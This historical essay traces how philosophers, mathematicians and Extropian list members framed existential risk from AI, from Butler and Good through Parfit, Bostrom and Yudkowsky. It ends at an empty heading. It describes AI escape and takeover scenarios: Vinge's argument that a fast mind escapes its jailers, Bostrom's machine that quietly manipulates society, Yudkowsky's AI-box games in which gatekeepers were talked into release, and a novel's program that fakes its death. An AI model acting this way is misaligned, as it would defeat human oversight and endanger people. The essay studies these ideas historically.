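# How philosophers framed the existential risk from artificial intelligence

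## The question and the terms it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or leave humanity alive but permanently cut off from most of what its future might have held. Scientists, company heads and governments now debate this risk. Much of the vocabulary they use came to them through a few academic philosophers who wrote in the 2000s and 2010s, above all Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

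Short accounts of the subject often go further and treat philosophers as its founders. For example, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that the paradigm of AI safety (research on how to keep AI systems from causing harm) "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Roytburg and Miller are computer scientists, and their paper is about who collaborates with whom at AI conferences. They make this claim in a page of background, so it is a fair sample of what people in the field take for granted.

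Whether philosophers founded the field depends on who counts as a philosopher and what counts as founding. Bostrom is a philosopher by any ordinary standard, but Yudkowsky, who has no degree or university post, may not be. If founding a field means having its central idea first, neither man easily qualifies, because the statistician I. J. Good described a runaway growth of machine intelligence in 1965, before either was born.

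### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The risk of a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived on under it. Bostrom gave the phrase this broader meaning in a 2002 paper, though many people take it to mean only extinction.

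A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. The definition leaves open whether such an intellect would be conscious, what it would want, and whether it would be a machine, though nearly everyone who uses the word today has a machine in mind.

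An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more capable successor. Good coined the term and gave the reasoning behind it. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would be better designers still. Chalmers calls the same process the "singularity", a word that other writers use more loosely for any point at which technological change escapes human control or prediction. Engineers might also reach superintelligence without an explosion, through decades of ordinary progress, and some disputes about AI risk are actually disagreements about how quickly machine intelligence would improve.

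Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose that engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no mess, and the robot learns to cover the camera, collecting the reward while the floor stays dirty. This failure of alignment is harmless, but the worry about superintelligence is that a similar mismatch in a far more capable system might be impossible to correct. Much of the debate predates the word "alignment". In the 2000s Yudkowsky wrote instead of "friendly AI", a term he coined for systems designed from the start not to harm people. Researchers also disagree about what alignment ought to mean. According to Roytburg and Miller, people in AI safety treat it as a problem of control, while people in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination by systems already in use, treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system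 serves. Defining alignment by the intentions of designers or users leans towards the safety side, because it doesn't mention anyone else the system affects.

Two movements are also part of this history. Transhumanism is the movement of people who think we should use technology to surpass human biological limits. They hope for much longer lives, for drugs or implants that sharpen the mind, and in some cases for minds that run on computers. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. For example, an effective altruist might compare how many lives different charities save per pound and give to the one that saves the most. According to Ord's biography on the website Edge, he co-founded the movement, which aims "to use reason and evidence to help others as much as possible". The movement became connected with existential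 risk later, when some effective altruists concluded that reducing it was one of the best uses of their money and time.

### Who counts as a philosopher

Universities provide two fairly firm tests of who counts as a philosopher: a degree in philosophy and a post teaching or researching it. Bostrom meets both, since his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics (1996 to 2000), a lectureship in philosophy at Yale, a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and a professorship there from 2008 to 2024. From 2005 to 2024 he also directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on humanity's long-run prospects.

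Chalmers passes them too, although he started in mathematics. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists an honours degree in pure mathematics from Adelaide and a period as a graduate student in mathematics at Oxford, followed by a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science at Indiana University. According to Edge, he did his doctoral work in Douglas Hofstadter's artificial intelligence research group. He now holds a chair of philosophy and neural science at New York University. Other philosophers know him mainly for his work on consciousness, especially the "hard problem" of why physical processes in a brain should come with any experience at all, and he already had a large reputation when he began writing about the intelligence explosion.

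Ord earned his doctorate in philosophy at Oxford in 2009, and The Conversation describes his background as both theoretical computer science and analytic philosophy. He worked at Bostrom's institute for years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* now lists him as a senior researcher at the Initiative, a post more in AI policy than in philosophy. MacAskill also earned his doctorate in philosophy at Oxford and taught philosophy there.

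Three of these four had formal training in mathematics or computing. Bostrom's first degree included mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, and he wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience. It is therefore wrong to criticize the group as philosophers who had never studied the technical subject. But none of the four made a career of building AI systems, and their arguments are mostly about what AI might become rather than the systems that existed when they wrote.

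Good is harder to classify. He is usually called a statistician, which is fair. He worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, helped to found modern Bayesian statistics (which treats probability as a degree of belief that should be revised in light of evidence), and became professor of statistics at Virginia Tech in 1967. His training was in mathematics, and no philosophy department employed him in 1965, when he published the idea of an intelligence explosion. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) also lists a secondary appointment as adjunct professor in its philosophy department, but a biography on the University of St Andrews website dates that appointment to 1984, nineteen years after he published the idea. Philosophy still has some claim to the idea, because the foundations of probability are a philosophical subject and Good wrote about them for decades, sometimes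 in philosophy journals.

Eric Drexler is an engineer whose writing on nanotechnology in the 1980s also discussed the dangers of advanced AI. He took all three of his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the last under Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit for the study of nanotechnology. Decades later he held a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Nobody claims that this post made him a philosopher, so employment in a philosophy faculty is not enough without training in the subject.

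Scientific American's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* calls Yudkowsky an "artificial-intelligence theorist" and notes that he never attended college. He did not attend high school either. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a private nonprofit in Berkeley that he founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

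There is still a case for calling Yudkowsky a philosopher. He writes about ethics and decision theory (the study of what it is rational to choose), which are standard parts of philosophy. He has also published with academics, including a chapter on the ethics of artificial intelligence that he wrote with Bostrom for a 2014 Cambridge University Press handbook. Some philosophers never held a university chair, including David Hume, who applied for two and got neither. Many of Yudkowsky's arguments are philosophical, whether or not he is called a philosopher.

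If anyone who reasons at length about minds and values is a philosopher, then "philosophers founded the field" is close to true by definition, because nobody could have raised the question of superintelligence without such reasoning. The claim becomes worth testing when "philosopher" means someone with academic training and a university post in philosophy, because we can then ask what the universities contributed that independent writers could not. In this narrower sense, which implies nothing about the quality of anyone's work, Bostrom, Chalmers, Ord and MacAskill are philosophers, and Yudkowsky, Good and Drexler are not.

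Even the narrow sense does not sort people neatly, because a person can belong to both a philosophy department and a movement outside it. In 1998, while still a doctoral student, Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce. His publications include papers in *Mind* and the *Journal of Philosophy*, two leading philosophy journals, as well as a *Transhumanist FAQ*. One cannot tell from such a person's degree whether an idea came from academic philosophy or from the movement.

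### What counts as founding

Roytburg and Miller use the verb "originates", but they also credit a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, with turning the philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five research problems. Someone who thinks of a field as a body of researchers with shared problems might date its founding to that paper. Roytburg and Miller also mix different periods. The view they attribute to Yudkowsky, that any superintelligence derived from current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction, is about the AI of the 2020s, but he started his institute two decades earlier.

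The word "founder" can cover four contributions: origination, formulation, legitimation and transmission. The history of the intelligence explosion has examples of all four. Good published the idea in 1965. About 45 years later, Chalmers set it out as an argument with explicit premises and presented it to an academic readership. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought it to a very large public. It would be odd to call only one of them the founder, since each contributed something different.

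Origination means having an idea first. The evidence for it is a dated statement, but no statement can establish priority conclusively, because an earlier one may turn up and refute the claim. Good remarked in 1965 that it was curious how seldom people made his point outside science fiction, which implies that people had already made it there. Publication dates can also mislead, because much of the early talk about superintelligence took place on email lists, where an idea might circulate for years before anybody printed it. An earlier date does not show influence either, since two people can reach the same idea separately. To prove that one took it from the other, a historian also needs a citation, a letter or a membership list.

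Formulation means stating an idea exactly. A reader can identify it by comparing two texts to see what the later one defines that the earlier one left vague, and whether the change affects any conclusion. People had written about human extinction long before Bostrom, but his definition grouped extinction with permanent ruin that humanity survives. Anyone who accepts it has to worry about outcomes that a student of extinction alone would ignore. Giving an old idea a new name is a much smaller achievement, but it is easily mistaken for formulation because later writers cite whoever supplied the name.

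Legitimation means giving an idea academic standing, and the evidence for it here is in places of publication and appointments. Bostrom's early paper on the arrival of superintelligence appeared in 1998 in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, and his paper on existential risk in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online journal with transhumanist roots. In 1999, *Mind* published his paper on the doomsday argument, which reasons from one's place in the order of human births that extinction soon is more likely than one would have thought. A leading philosophy journal was therefore already willing to publish a paper about human extinction, provided that it was a puzzle about probability. The AI arguments reached comparable places later, with *Minds and Machines*, a journal of philosophy and computing, in 2012 and Oxford University Press in 2014. That order suggests,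 but does not prove, that Bostrom earned his standing with one set of problems and then used it to win acceptance for work on another. Editors might also have become more receptive because AI was improving, and one would want to know how they treated similar arguments from authors without an Oxford affiliation.

Transmission is spreading an idea to people who act on it. Citations are an obvious but crude measure of it. Bostrom reports more than 31,000 academic citations and translations into more than 30 languages, but both figures cover everything he has written, including work on human enhancement and on whether we live in a computer simulation. Some citations may also be mere courtesies. Testimony can be better evidence if it is specific. If a funder names the book he read, the year he read it and the grant that followed, others can check his account against the record. A general tribute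 made years later by someone who gains from the association is much weaker evidence.

The same caution applies to what the philosophers claim for themselves. Bostrom writes in his CV that his work "pioneered" the concept of an existential risk. People write CVs to look good, so this is decent evidence of how he sees his role but weak evidence that he came first. "Pioneered" could mean that he was the first to think of the concept or the first to define it properly, and the evidence for the second is much stronger.

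## Machines, extinction and future people before 1996

Before the mid-1990s, two groups of writers who had little contact with each other developed the ideas behind today's concern about AI. Mathematicians, engineers and novelists asked whether machines might escape human control, while a few moral philosophers asked how bad human extinction would be, usually with nuclear war in mind.

### Machines that escape control

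The English novelist Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines evolve much as animals do, with human use taking the place of natural selection, and that people are therefore creating their own successors. He expected people to survive as the machines' equivalent of horses and dogs, and probably to be better off, because the machines would need them for repairs and reproduction. Even so, he ended by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

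*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophe, lists Butler's letter as the first statement of machine intelligence as an existential risk. That is generous, because much of the letter is a joke (Butler looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"). But Butler did describe how people could lose control without violence, by coming to depend on their machines.

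Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler's later novel *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, one of two radio talks he gave in 1951. He reasoned that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another and would soon outstrip us, so we should expect them to take control "at some stage". In the other talk he said that even if we could keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

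It isn't clear how worried Turing was. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) reads the talks as satire of intellectuals who feared for their own standing, though he thinks Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible. If he is right, the talks show that Turing thought a machine takeover was possible, but not that he feared one.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with a program that played checkers. The program reviewed past games to adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer. Such machines plainly worried Wiener, and he drew two lessons from them.

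One concern was the speed of machines. People might in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has acted, when the understanding is useless. For example, a factory programmed for maximum output could make so many unsaleable bottles that it bankrupted its owner before he learned that he should have stopped it.

Wiener's other lesson was about the purposes we give machines. He compared machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants exactly what one asks for. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener imagined a learning machine that an army had trained on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules but sacrifice the nation's survival. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine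 once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire.

Wiener's concern is very close to what researchers now call alignment. It doesn't require superintelligence, because the machines need only be fast and hard to interrupt. But he thought the danger would grow with their ability, and he compared the problem to slavery. A slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

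### Good's intelligence explosion

None of these writers had explained why machine intelligence should grow very quickly once it reached the human level. The mathematician John von Neumann came close in 1949, when he said that automata above a certain complexity could build others more complex than themselves, and that this process might become "explosive". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, applied the idea to intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a version from 1959, six years before the famous one, in which Good wrote that the result could be utopia or "the extermination of the human race".

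In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. If it was itself the best machine people could design, it could design one better than itself, and each new machine could do the same. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

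The argument is short because it assumes that someone can build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good argued separately that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only about twice as much. He gave no evidence for that figure.

Good's argument also assumes that the improvements do not shrink too quickly. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, after 50 improvements the machines are more than 100 times as capable as the first. But if the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first, even though every generation is better than the last. Good's premises are compatible with both cases, but only the first is an intelligence explosion.

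Finally, Good assumes that because the machine could design better machines, they would be built. But somebody has to want them, and somebody or something has to build them, which takes materials, factories and time for testing. Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with premises that address some of these gaps.

Good's conclusion depended on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit this condition when they quote him, as James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and a page of Good's sayings on the website organism.earth leaves it out. Barrat also points to the opening sentence of Good's paper, which states that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good therefore thought the machine both necessary and dangerous. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would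 build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

By 1970 Good was thinking harder about control. He rejected the suggestion that we could just switch off the power, because a clever machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wrote that we should therefore watch the machine's "motivation", as we do with politicians. In a biographical note in 1998, he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent us from stopping the machines. Good wrote the note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there. Barrat later found it among Good's papers, so it can hardly have influenced the debate before Barrat published it.

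### Growth, inheritance and escape

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, set out a series of future milestones for AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He estimated that self-improving AI would arrive between 1991 and 2045. The milestones extended to machines with abilities well beyond those of a single person.

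Solomonoff also described an "infinity point", at which the growth of machine ability would in theory become infinite. As a simplified example, suppose that a team of researchers are themselves programs, and that they take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Physical limits would stop this somewhere, but the example shows that faster thinking could produce very rapid growth even without cleverer ideas.

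Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted that intelligent machines were dangerous but recommended building them anyway. In *Mind Children* (1988), which Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that they "threaten our existence" because they would have huge advantages in any competition with us. But he argued that a virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun would destroy a culture that stood still, and that only a fast-growing one had a chance of lasting forever. Because he thought of the machines as humanity's descendants, he could count their survival as a kind of success even if biological humans disappeared. This offers little reassurance to people who don't regard the machines as our descendants.

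Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was less cheerful. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He praised Good for recognizing the runaway growth of machine intelligence but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. That criticism is fair to the 1965 passage Vinge quotes, but less fair to what Good wrote in 1959 and 1970.

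Vinge's main contribution was his argument against the obvious safeguards. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman systems and examining their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to plan for every 32 seconds the jailers experienced, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape. He also rejected building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and competition would therefore favour the dangerous version. He listed human extinction among the possible results but thought it might not be the most frightening.

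### How bad would extinction be?

Vinge and his predecessors mostly assumed that extinction would be terrible. The philosophers who examined this assumption began from ethics. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and utilitarian (someone who thinks we should produce the greatest total happiness), argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the time at which a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Future people therefore count as much as we do, apart from our uncertainty about how our actions will affect them and whether they will exist at all. He concluded that, from a utilitarian point of view, it would be the greatest conceivable crime if everyone refused to have children. No one would be killed, so for Sidgwick the crime consists entirely in the lost happiness of people who never exist.

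The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit returned to the question at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took it as agreed that the second is worse than the first and the third worse still, and asked which of these two differences is greater.

Parfit thought that the difference between a war that killed 99 per cent of people and extinction was very much greater than the difference between peace and that war. He expected most people to think the opposite, and they would be right if only deaths counted. The world had roughly 4.8 billion people in 1984, so the 99 per cent war would kill about 4.75 billion, and killing everyone would add only about 48 million. But the survivors of the 99 per cent war could eventually rebuild. Civilization is only a few thousand years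 old, and Parfit estimated that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. Extinction would therefore eliminate almost all of possible human history as well as the last 48 million people.

As an invented example, if the survivors' descendants settled at one billion people, each living for 80 years, there would be about 12.5 million billion further lives over a billion years. This is more than two million times the 4.75 billion deaths in the 99 per cent war. Even if the survivors had only a one in a thousand chance of recovering, the expected loss from killing them too would be far larger than the loss from those deaths.

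Such a calculation counts the absence of future happy people as a loss. Many philosophers disagree, because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist do not miss anything. Someone with this view can still think that extinction is dreadful for those who die in it, but will probably agree with the majority about Parfit's comparison. Parfit himself had shown earlier in the same book that adding up total happiness leads to what he called the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He could not find a theory of population that avoided every such problem.

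Parfit therefore gave another reason for his answer, one that does not depend on adding up happiness. Science, art and moral progress might matter most, and their greatest achievements could lie in the future. He noted that ethics without religion was a very young subject. This argument is less vulnerable to the repugnant conclusion, but it requires accepting that achievements can be valuable beyond what they do for particular people. Ord and MacAskill later made Parfit's comparison central to longtermism, but Parfit was writing about nuclear weapons and did not connect it to machines.

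John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, came closest to joining the two subjects. In *The End of the World* (1996) he surveyed possible causes of extinction, from disease and asteroids to physics experiments, and estimated that humanity had about a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries. He also argued that the doomsday argument gave people reason to take such risks more seriously, and complained that some philosophical theories made extinction seem acceptable.

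Machines take up only a small part of Leslie's book. He considered a nuclear war started by computer error, the collapse of computer networks on which people had come to depend, and, in discussing Moravec, the replacement of humans by intelligent machines. He doubted that this replacement would be desirable, since the machines might not be conscious. Good had also considered unconscious machines in 1970. He wrote that a society of them would have a value of zero, which was better than a human society in which most people were miserable. Good was one of the few writers on machines who tried to say how bad extinction would be, but he compared the machine society only with unhappy human ones and did not count the happy future that humanity might lose.

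### What philosophers of AI discussed instead

Academic philosophers who wrote about AI in these decades argued mainly over whether a machine could think. Turing had posed this question in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the journal *Mind* in 1950. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the answer was no, using Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true statement that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mind can see that the statement is true, so no machine can equal a mind. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill relies on having a body and on background know-how that nobody can write down as rules. In 1980 John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives perfect answers without understanding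 a word.

If Lucas or Dreyfus was right, computers might never reach the abilities in Good's definition, and the explosion might never start. Searle's argument gives no reason to think the danger is smaller. The man in the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker does, and by the same reasoning a machine could plan a war as well as a general without understanding anything. Vinge conceded that the singularity might never come if Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right, but he did not need to concede this about Searle.

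### What was missing

By 1996 no single category covered all of these outcomes. Leslie wrote about extinction, which leaves out Butler's tame and comfortable humans. It also leaves out the scenario of Maxwell Cade, who argued in 1966 that rivalry between nations would push them to hand power to machines and end in a worldwide dictatorship. If either condition were permanent, humanity might lose most of its future without dying out. Parfit had explained why losing the future matters so much, but only for the case where everyone dies.

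There was also no general account of what goals a machine would have. Wiener had shown how a badly chosen purpose could cause a disaster, and Good had told people to watch the machine's motivation, but neither explained why machines with quite different purposes might all resist being switched off. Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) depicts a program that learns to preserve itself and gather resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. But Ryan showed this behaviour in only one machine and did not argue that it should be expected in others.

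There was also no institution devoted to the problem. In 1970 Good had called for an association to consider ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Drexler's Foresight Institute mainly studied nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky's institute did not exist until thirty years after Good's appeal.

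## Transhumanist mailing lists, 1988 to 2004

In the 1990s, the closest thing to the association Good had called for was an email list. Its members were transhumanists, many of whom looked forward to superhuman machines.

### The Extropians

Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to decay. More had moved from Britain to California, where he studied philosophy. He had changed his name from Max O'Connor as a constant reminder to keep improving. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits him with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. More's principles for the movement included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", the libertarian idea that good social arrangements can arise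 without anyone directing them. He later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society".

The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list, which opened in 1991, may have mattered most. The regulars included Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology and later an economist, and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) also counts Drexler as an Extropian and reports that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both joined in the 1990s, often corresponded.

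Members hoped for much longer lives, for nanotechnology, and for "uploading", the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Many were interested in cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. A reporter for The Observer, in *The Tomorrow People* (1995), felt the ground shift while reading Hanson's ideas, and remarked that "Down isn't an Extropian direction." The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was harsher, writing in *The Extropian Creed* that Extropians wanted to get rid of governments, moral strictures and eventually humanity itself.

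The list could be insular. In August 1997 someone asked whether any smart person understood the arguments for expecting a very strange future and still disagreed, and Bostrom replied that he couldn't think of one. But members disagreed with each other, including about whether superhuman machines would kill everyone.

### Could one machine destroy humanity?

They argued about this over two days in September 1996, in a thread called *Thinking about the future*. Hanson had suggested that the police would hunt down an AI that misbehaved. On 3 September Bostrom (1996) replied that this might work for a machine only somewhat cleverer than people, which its makers could switch off in the laboratory. He worried about one that thought a million times faster than a human brain. Such a machine might notice patterns in society that look to us like coincidences, and use them to steer public opinion through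 suggestions that each seemed reasonable. It would appear perfectly decent throughout. How much harm it could do would depend on how much psychology and sociology people had yet to discover, and on how close the world already was to some disaster. He thought a single malicious machine of this kind could probably annihilate humanity "within decades".

Hanson answered the same afternoon. He agreed that we would be at the mercy of one hostile machine if everyone else was far behind, but he said this would be true of anyone with vastly superior technology. He expected that in practice no AI would be far ahead of the others, so they could police each other.

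Eric Watt Forste instead doubted that a superintelligence would want to destroy humanity. He argued that it would have many projects, and that most of them would go better with human cooperation. Any wish to destroy humanity would therefore lose out to its other wishes, much as bloodlust in people usually loses out to their desire for money or sex. He asked for counterarguments.

Dan Clemmensen had already written on 3 September that a machine that could improve itself would need weeks rather than decades, and that it would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it actively aimed to preserve us. The next day he answered Forste with an example. If a superintelligence decided that more computing capacity would best serve its goals, it might turn all available resources into computers, "wiping out humanity as a trivial side effect". Clemmensen said he could think of many goals that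 would lead it to do so.

This is a good reply to Forste, who had assumed that a machine would destroy us only if it wanted to. It also anticipates what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as acquiring resources. But Clemmensen wrote only a few sentences, and he didn't say which goals he had in mind or look for other means they might share.

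Bostrom also replied to Hanson on 4 September, arguing that an AI that could redesign itself might pull so far ahead that it would win before anyone else knew the contest had begun. Even if progress was slower, engineers would use the first machine's discoveries to build the others, which might inherit its values and side with it against us. He suggested three reasons why the first machine might be bad: someone could misprogram it, a bad group could build it, or sufficiently intelligent beings might all conclude that humans should no longer exist. He wondered whether we should perhaps let that happen if they were right. In his later work he argued against relying on any such convergence, since almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal.

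### How fast would machines improve?

Hanson and Bostrom disagreed mainly about whether one machine could get far ahead, which depends on how quickly machines can improve themselves. Yudkowsky, then 17, raised this question with Hanson in November 1996, arguing that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, so the process should keep accelerating. Hanson replied that getting smarter might also become harder, perhaps so much harder that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. He thought we knew far too little to rule this out.

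Yudkowsky (1996) answered with the reasoning behind Solomonoff's "infinity point". If computer power doubles every two years and the researchers are computers, that power becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky claimed that this growth would outpace any increase in a task's difficulty.

That is wrong because he assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which Hanson had questioned. If each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the last, but the researchers also think twice as fast each time, every doubling takes two calendar years. Computers keep improving but never become infinitely powerful. If each doubling takes three times as much thinking as the last, the doublings take 2 years, then 3, then 4½, and progress slows.

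In September 1998 Hanson asked Yudkowsky for a better reason to expect very fast growth than the claim that superintelligence would be unlike anything we had known. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had designed the system and was explaining how he thought it would work. Nobody had built it, so Hanson still had no evidence of the kind he wanted. Vinge joined the list's wider debate about the singularity that month, and a selection of 15 posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) is still online.

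### Yudkowsky changes his mind

At this stage Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come soon. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from September 1998, he recalled reading Vinge's prediction and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the prediction, he wrote *Staring Into the Singularity*, which he announced to the list in November 1996. In the announcement he proposed an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity "as fast as possible!"

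Yudkowsky (1999) then described, in *The Plan to Singularity*, the technologies and efforts needed to hasten the Singularity, and proposed an institution to pursue them. The Singularity Institute grew out of this plan in July 2000 and is now known for warning against superintelligence.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky explained his earlier confidence. He had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he believed that if people survived long enough to reach the singularity, the singularity would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he began to think about making AI friendly, he didn't emotionally believe that he could fail. He wrote this account years later, but it is unflattering to him and fits what he wrote at the time.

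### When a subgoal takes over

By 2001 he was treating the goals of machines as a problem to be solved. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work he wrote for the institute that year, discusses how to design a machine's goals and how the design could fail. He called one failure a "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal undermines the goal it is supposed to serve.

His best-known example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Someone asks an AI to prove it. More computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, and everyone dies. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* suggests the idea may have come from Marvin Minsky. Clemmensen's 1996 machine behaves the same way.

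A subgoal could take over in a machine whose top goal is to help people. Suppose the machine adopts the subgoal of proving the hypothesis because a proof would give people 10 units of benefit. Seizing a city's electricity would raise the chance of a proof by 20 percentage points, an expected benefit of 2 units, but it would do 1,000 units of harm to the city's residents. If the machine evaluates every step by its effect on the top goal, it will leave the electricity alone. But if it has stored "prove the hypothesis" as valuable in itself, without the reason for it, the harm to residents no longer enters the calculation, so it takes the electricity.

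Yudkowsky's main safeguard was to build the machine so that it valued a subgoal only as long as it predicted that the subgoal would serve the goal above it. He also wanted the machine to treat what its programmers told it about right and wrong as evidence about its goal, and to recognize that this evidence could be mistaken. It would then have a reason to let them correct it.

Tracing every step back to the top goal helps only if that goal is right. A machine whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis could do this without error and still kill everyone. Wiener's warning about the purpose we put into a machine concerned the same problem, as does Bostrom's later example of a machine that makes paperclips.

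### Talking a way out of the box

Another proposal was to lock the machine up until people were satisfied that its goals were safe. By 2002 Yudkowsky was running a second list, SL4, for people who already took the singularity seriously. The name is short for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future someone can contemplate calmly. Many SL4 members proposed confinement. Yudkowsky told them that a superhuman machine would persuade its keepers to let it out, and they answered that they could always say no.

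Yudkowsky (2002) proposed a test, which he described to the Extropians that July in *AI-Box Experiments*. He would play the AI in a private chat, and a volunteer would play the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could resolve in advance never to release him. Yudkowsky would pay ten dollars if he failed to get out. He played against Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, and both let him out.

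Another member, Michael Wiik, called the exercise ridiculous and asked what would happen if the AI player lied. Yudkowsky replied that cheating wouldn't help, because the AI could win only if the gatekeeper announced that he had released it. The exercise was meant to refute people who said they couldn't imagine being convinced to release an AI.

The two games showed that someone can expect to hold firm and then give in, even to another human. But a gatekeeper who knows he is playing a game, with ten dollars at stake, has much less reason to refuse than one who thinks lives depend on it. He might even let the AI out because he wants others to take the danger seriously. Nobody can check whether this happened, because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret. He thought readers would otherwise say they wouldn't have fallen for that argument. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*,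 he later played three more games and lost two.

### What should the machine want?

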